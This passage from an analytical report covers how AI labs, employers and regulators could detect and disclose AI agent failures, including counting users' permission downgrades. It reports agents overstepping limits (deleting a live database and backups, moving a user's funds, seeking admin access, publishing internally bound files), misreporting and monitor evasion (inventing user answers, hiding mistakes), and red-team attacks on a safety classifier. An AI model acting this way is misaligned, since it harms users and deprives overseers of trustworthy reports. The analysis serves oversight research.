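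A contained overstep with no visible damage could still meet the EU's threshold if it breached a law that protects a fundamental right, such as data protection law. An agent might cause such a breach by emailing a patient's medical records to the wrong person, even if the user recalled the message and removed the agent's access to email.

Rules may soon require more disclosure. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the White House's new AI task force said developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models, and days later put a senior defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin sent in November, still lists sharing incident information as future work.

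These rules mainly address developers and other organisations, so a private user who quietly restricts an agent breaks none of them. A developer can report only what it has found or been told. It may also hesitate to report more than it must because, as Hoefer points out, a candid account of what failed and who knew about it could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer trying to prevent a repeat.

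### Warnings and a catalogue of failures

Incident databases can be valuable without showing how common failures are. A single well-documented case proves that a failure is possible, which is often enough to justify a precaution. In the PocketOS case, the agent hit a credential problem in a test environment and then deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. According to Halamish and Tokarev, recovery relied partly on a three-month-old copy stored elsewhere. A company doesn't need to know whether this happens once in a thousand projects or once in a million to decide that agents shouldn't have access to its backups.

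Smaller cases can be just as instructive. In one case from Cyera's collection, a user asked Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position. The agent moved almost all of the user's available balance, about 1,446 units of a dollar-pegged digital currency, into a different account. The user reported it as a bug. From that report, anyone building a trading agent can learn to require separate approval for transfers between accounts.

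Missing cases also affect a catalogue of failure types less than they affect a count. When Wang and colleagues checked overlooked records, they found 23 incidents, all of which fitted one of their 12 existing types. If a thirteenth type had made up 12% of the overlooked incidents, the chance of finding none among 23 would have been only about 5% (0.88²³ ≈ 0.05). Their catalogue therefore probably includes nearly all the common types of failure in these two repositories. It could still lack a type that users always fix in private, because the overlooked records were also public.

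Many entries would be more useful with more detail. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that reporting systems rely largely on public information. This leaves out sensitive material such as the agent's browser history and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Without these, a reader may know that an agent deleted a folder but not whether it misread the request or ignored it.

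Enkrypt AI's registry records whether a safeguard existed and whether it held. A similar field for what the user restricted afterwards would take little work to add. It would cover only cases that became public, but would give researchers dated examples of failures paired with the restrictions that followed.

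## What could AI labs monitor after release?

AI labs could count how often users restrict an agent, broken down by model, tool and release, and review consenting users' sessions when a count jumps. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already check real usage for bad behaviour without waiting for complaints. None of them appears to have published figures on these restrictions.

### What labs do now

Much of this work relies on language models, rather than staff, to read sessions. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the system anonymises the data and extracts only general patterns. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy also left out any group of similar actions that involved too few tool calls or customers. Leaving out small groups protects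 users, but a new kind of overstep usually starts with a few customers, so an analysis like this could miss it until it had spread.

OpenAI has tested something close to a de-scoping signal. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. They looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judged whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, a user wanted an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without confirmation or a backup, and the user replied that all their data was gone. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect without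 that reply.

A user's mood is probably a weaker signal with agents than with chatbots, because someone who leaves an agent running for an hour writes very little for a model to interpret. Users can downgrade an agent without writing anything.

OpenAI also monitors agents while they work. *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes a system for OpenAI's Astra models that pauses or ends a conversation if the agent may have misread its instructions when handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. In some cases the user can read the findings and let the agent continue. OpenAI could learn from how often users refuse to continue, but a refusal doesn't always mean that the agent overstepped, because OpenAI tells anyone who is unsure to leave the task stopped.

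Google has built a similar monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, based on an analysis of a million coding-agent tasks, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). The company said most incidents flagged so far involved an agent misunderstanding its instructions or pursuing a goal too aggressively, rather than deliberately acting against Google. An overly aggressive agent may still do things its user never authorised.

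Feedback buttons collect less data than they seem to. When Claude Code users send a transcript with the feedback command, Anthropic keeps it for five years, but the short survey about how a session is going records only a rating. In the Claude chat apps, a thumbs-down stores the whole conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company removes the link to the user's ID before using this feedback, and doesn't combine it with the person's other conversations. This protects privacy, but it means an analyst probably couldn't tell whether someone who pressed thumbs-down later restricted the agent, and couldn't easily separate silent users from those who had complained.

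Labs can examine their own staff's use more freely. Anthropic uses auto mode as the default for all its internal Claude Code work and has described three actions that its classifier stopped. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control. These are clear oversteps, but a lab is a poor place to study why failures go unreported, since its employees presumably know whom to tell.

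### Harm found without a complaint

The best published example of finding harm in customers' sessions without a complaint comes from Anthropic. From May to June 2026, it examined Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

One scale measured the severity of the harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scored 10. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent did something with a severity of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity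 level tested.

These percentages are not rates for all use of Claude Code, because they cover only sessions that the pipeline had already found suspicious. They may not even show which mode is safer overall. Imagine 100,000 sessions in each mode, of which the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. (These numbers are invented.) Serious unrequested harm would then occur in

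1,000 × 6.3% = 63 manual sessions and 3,000 × 2.4% = 72 auto mode sessions.

Auto mode would look much safer among flagged sessions but slightly worse among all sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode, so either mode could actually be safer.

Users may also choose the two modes for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work in which an agent can seriously damage those systems.

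The re-graded sessions would still be a good starting point for studying downgrades, because Anthropic selected them without requiring a complaint and the second scale separates harm the user requested from harm the agent chose. Anthropic could check how many of these users restricted the agent within a week and compare that rate with the rate among similar users. The difference would be the excess downgrade rate for serious oversteps.

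### What downgrade data would add

A lab could count downgrades for each permission to help decide what to investigate. The total might stay flat after a new release even if twice as many users revoked the agent's permission to send email. Live monitors are designed to detect dangers that somebody has already listed. OpenAI's monitor covers sensitive data and destructive changes, so it might not flag an agent that reorganised a second project nobody had mentioned. Some of the users annoyed by this would still restrict the agent, and the counts would include those restrictions.

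The same counts would help test claims about trust. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in auto-approve as "a steady accumulation of trust", but acknowledges that its default settings may explain part of the rise. It also argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

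Fewer interventions could mean that the agent needed less help, that staff were checking less, or both. The rising success rate supports the first explanation, although Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

By tracking downgrades, labs could learn whether users on tight settings had ever tried looser ones, which the share of users on manual approval doesn't show. If 90 of 100 users on manual approval had never left it, habit might explain much of the overhang, and better tools or clearer information might persuade them to delegate more. If 60 of the 100 had tried auto-approve and returned to manual approval, many would be acting on experience with their own work, which should make a lab less confident that its models are ready for more autonomy.

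### From a cluster of downgrades to a published finding

This example of an investigation uses invented numbers. In a normal week, 100 of an agent's 50,000 users withdraw its permission to send email. In the week after a new model comes out, 180 do.

If the users act independently, a count of 100 has a standard deviation of about √100 = 10, so an increase of 80 is very unlikely to be chance. But the lab is probably watching many counts. With 200 of them and an alarm set at two standard deviations above normal, it would get about five false alarms a week (200 × 2.3%). At three standard deviations, it would get about one a month. Real counts vary more than this because news and product changes affect many people at once, so the lab might also wait to see whether the increase lasts a second week.

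Next, analysts check for causes other than a fault in the model. The email connector may have broken, or a redesign may have made the permission easier to find. If only half the users have the new model, a fault in it should raise the number of restrictions only in that half, while a news story should raise it in both.

If the increase remains after these checks, reviewers compare consenting users' sessions from just before a withdrawal with those of similar consenting users who changed nothing, without knowing which are which. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a method that would suit this step. The researchers studied 8,600 real sessions from the public SWE-chat data and their own company's use of coding agents. A language model applied a written rubric to each session, comparing what the agent told the user with the evidence in its tool outputs. For every session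 marked severe, a second model made the best case for the agent and then decided whether to uphold the verdict. The researchers read cases where the two models disagreed and revised the rubric.

They found severe "overselling", where an agent gives a misleadingly positive account of its work, in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, and severe "monitor evasion", where it weakens checks on its work without permission, in 1.9%. In one session, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design choices, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice each time and saved the results as the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from. A reviewer can see the blank answers in the transcript, but a settings log would contain no sign of the problem.

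In the invented investigation, reviewers find that the new model sent unrequested follow-up emails in 12 of 60 sessions that preceded a withdrawal and in 2 of 60 comparison sessions. They now know what to look for, but they chose the sessions for being suspicious, so they can't tell how common the behaviour is overall. The lab therefore searches a random sample of 10,000 sessions it has permission to read, including sessions from users who restricted nothing, and finds the behaviour in 30 of them, or 0.3%. The lab should publish that rate, along with a description of the behaviour and what it did in response.

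OpenAI has a procedure that could handle the last step. It introduced the procedure in September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee can flag a suspected case for review. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think a case should be disclosed can appeal to senior leadership if they are overruled.

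*“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all six cases came from unreleased research models or training runs. They therefore show little about how OpenAI would handle a finding from customers' sessions, where it would have to remove identifying details or ask permission. The cases also suggest that an incident can take longer to discover than to publish. One of the uploads dated from the previous October, yet OpenAI says it observed the behaviour in all six reports within the last six months.

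### Consent and privacy

A record of a permission change contains much less than a transcript, but it can still be very sensitive, for example if it shows that someone disconnected a fertility app on a particular evening. A lab should tell users that it counts permission changes, and it should need separate permission to read the session before a change.

Some people restrict an agent because they want the lab to see less, and opening their transcripts to find out why would justify their concern. The re-graded Claude Code sessions and the ChatGPT conversations show that a lab can do useful work with only the data it is permitted to use.

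Minimum group sizes protect users' privacy but hide rare problems. If a lab publishes figures only for groups of at least 50 users, outsiders won't hear about an overstep that affected 30 users of an obscure tool. The lab could set a lower minimum for its safety team. The team might then investigate those 30 cases with the users' consent and publish a description without a count.

### Business customers

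Labs see much less of what businesses do. According to Anthropic's 2025 *Data policies*, Claude Code turned off telemetry, error reports and bug reports by default for customers who used it through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex service. Businesses that build their own agents on a lab's API can also add restrictions in their own software, where the lab can't see them.

Live monitoring has gaps too. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the system covers the Responses API but not Chat Completions, another of OpenAI's main interfaces for developers. It can send alerts to the customer's own systems, but an alert may not include the reason if OpenAI has agreed not to retain the customer's data. OpenAI also warns that the alerts are not a complete audit history.

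Customers can fill some of these gaps. Elastic's *Claude Code* integration feeds the agent's logs, including changes of permission mode, into a company's monitoring software. Anthropic exports the permission mode and the classifier's verdicts for its Cowork agent, and the customer can group events by user. An employer could use such records to count downgrades and send the lab only the totals.

This works only if the agent produces suitable records. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, found that the frameworks people use to build agents don't produce them consistently. Staff may also behave differently if they know a manager can see every downgrade, especially where the company sets targets for AI use. Employers should therefore keep these records out of performance reviews, or the counts will measure how safe people feel about restricting an agent.

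### Winning permissions back

A lab may see a downgrade mainly as lost business. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. It also says that users who have set a different default may get a one-time prompt to switch to auto mode. Anthropic has a safety argument for this, since auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. But the prompt could reach someone who had left auto mode because the agent deleted their work.

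If a sales team controls the downgrade figures, it will be tempted to respond with a more persuasive prompt to loosen restrictions. To make that harder, the safety team should see the figures first, and the product should ask why a user restricted the agent before it offers to restore the permission. The product could also wait a month before promoting the looser setting to that user, which would reduce the effect of promotion on the measurement.

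Restored permissions need to be interpreted as carefully as withdrawn ones. A user who restores email access after the lab has fixed the fault may have good reason to trust the agent again, while a user who does so after repeated reminders may just want them to stop. Publishing separate figures for these two groups would make it harder for a lab to present successful marketing as regained trust.

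OpenAI's appeal process offers some protection against suppressing findings for commercial reasons, but appeals go to senior leaders, who are also responsible for revenue. A public commitment to release downgrade figures on fixed dates would offer stronger protection, because a missing report would be obvious.

### Training an agent to avoid downgrades

The most dangerous use of downgrade data would be as a training signal. If a lab rewarded an agent for keeping its permissions, the agent could earn the reward by overstepping less or by making its oversteps harder to see. The chance that a session leads to a downgrade because of an overstep is

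P(overstep) × P(user notices) × P(downgrade once noticed).

For example, if these are 10%, 50% and 20%, the result is 1%. An agent could halve that to 0.5% by overstepping half as often, or by overstepping as often as before but concealing half of what users would have noticed. The training process would reward both equally.

Models can already learn to conceal things. Constantin reports that in one case OpenAI disclosed, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions during training to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without saying so. Nobody has linked this to training on downgrades, but it would be a bad idea to reward an agent with that tendency for keeping its users content.

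In her work on users' moods, Sheahan uses sentiment only to help choose which conversations the models examine, and writes that it is "not treated as a goal or optimization target". A lab could likewise use downgrades only to help choose which transcripts to review, and then train against the specific behaviour that reviewers find.

Even if no downgrade enters the training data, a lab that tests two versions of a model and releases the one with fewer downgrades is still selecting partly for concealment. To guard against this, it should review a random sample of sessions for each version. If downgrades fall but reviewers find as many oversteps as before, users have probably become less likely to notice or react to them, and the lab shouldn't count the fall as progress.

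### Detecting failures as they happen

Downgrades can't reveal a failure that every user misses, so labs could instead monitor the agent itself. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025), whose authors include staff from OpenAI and Microsoft, argues for automated systems that track an agent as it works, flag anomalies, and either stop it or call in a person.

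In this framework, how much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, how reversible they are, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design enables it to do. An agent that summarises documents needs less monitoring than one that transfers money, deletes records or sends messages. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in subtler ways than one that follows a fixed procedure. Since no single check catches everything, Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across a series of steps.

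This has two large advantages over waiting for downgrades. It can catch failures that users wouldn't notice, and it can sometimes prevent the damage. Even Sheahan's method, which starts from users' reactions, found some problems that the users didn't seem to have noticed, because a model then read the whole conversation.

Partnership on AI warns, though, that monitoring agents can cost about as much as running them, and that a badly calibrated system may overwhelm people with alerts or miss critical failures. OpenAI also cautions that its monitor may stop a conversation only after an action is complete, because it reviews actions while the agent keeps working.

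Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier by planting synthetic attacks in real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had designed the attacks to defeat the classifier, so the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, but the test does show that a detector needs an independent check on what it misses.

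Labs could monitor when users restrict an agent. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar argues that constraints assume you can predict failures, while monitoring exists for the ones you can't. But somebody still has to decide what a monitor should treat as suspicious. A user who restricts an agent over something that no detector flagged may have found a behavior the monitor should cover.

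A lab that can do only one of the two should build the detector, because it works even when users notice nothing and doesn't depend on anyone changing a setting. Once the detector exists, counting downgrades takes little extra work, at least for products whose settings the lab already records. The lab would have to interpret the counts alongside the detector's record, because a good detector will prevent some of the oversteps that lead to downgrades.

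### Who could hold the data

The table suggests what each party could see and publish. It describes possible arrangements, most of which don't exist yet.

| Holder | What it could see | What it could publish without exposing users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | Settings in their own products, and transcripts with consent | Downgrade rates by model and release, for groups above a minimum size | A commercial interest in the result |
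| Employers | Staff use of several vendors' agents, including through cloud services | Totals for each agent and type of failure | Small numbers, and staff who fear being watched |
| Outside researchers | Volunteers' settings across different agents, and public transcripts | Methods, overall rates and excerpts that volunteers have approved | Volunteers who may be unlike other users |
| Regulators | Whatever labs and employers must or choose to submit | Comparisons between labs | Dependence on what others count and send |

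Outside researchers can already do some of this monitoring without a lab's help, as the review of 8,600 sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* shows. The paper cautions against ranking the models, however, because each handled a different, non-random set of sessions. To compare agents, researchers would need to give them similar work or persuade labs to share figures for comparable users.

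Regulators are the natural choice for comparing labs, but existing legal reporting duties focus on much more serious events than a user withdrawing a permission. Regulators would also need a common definition of what to count. Without one, a lab that counts every disconnected tool would look worse than one that counts only users who stop using auto-approve, so both would have a reason to choose the narrower definition. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards, even for misalignment cases that labs discover on their own.

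Totals can still identify people when the group is small. If a company reports that one member of a six-person team restricted an agent on Tuesday, the other five may guess who it was. Employers could avoid this by combining several teams' totals and reporting them quarterly. They could describe any serious overstep to the lab separately, with the consent of the person affected.
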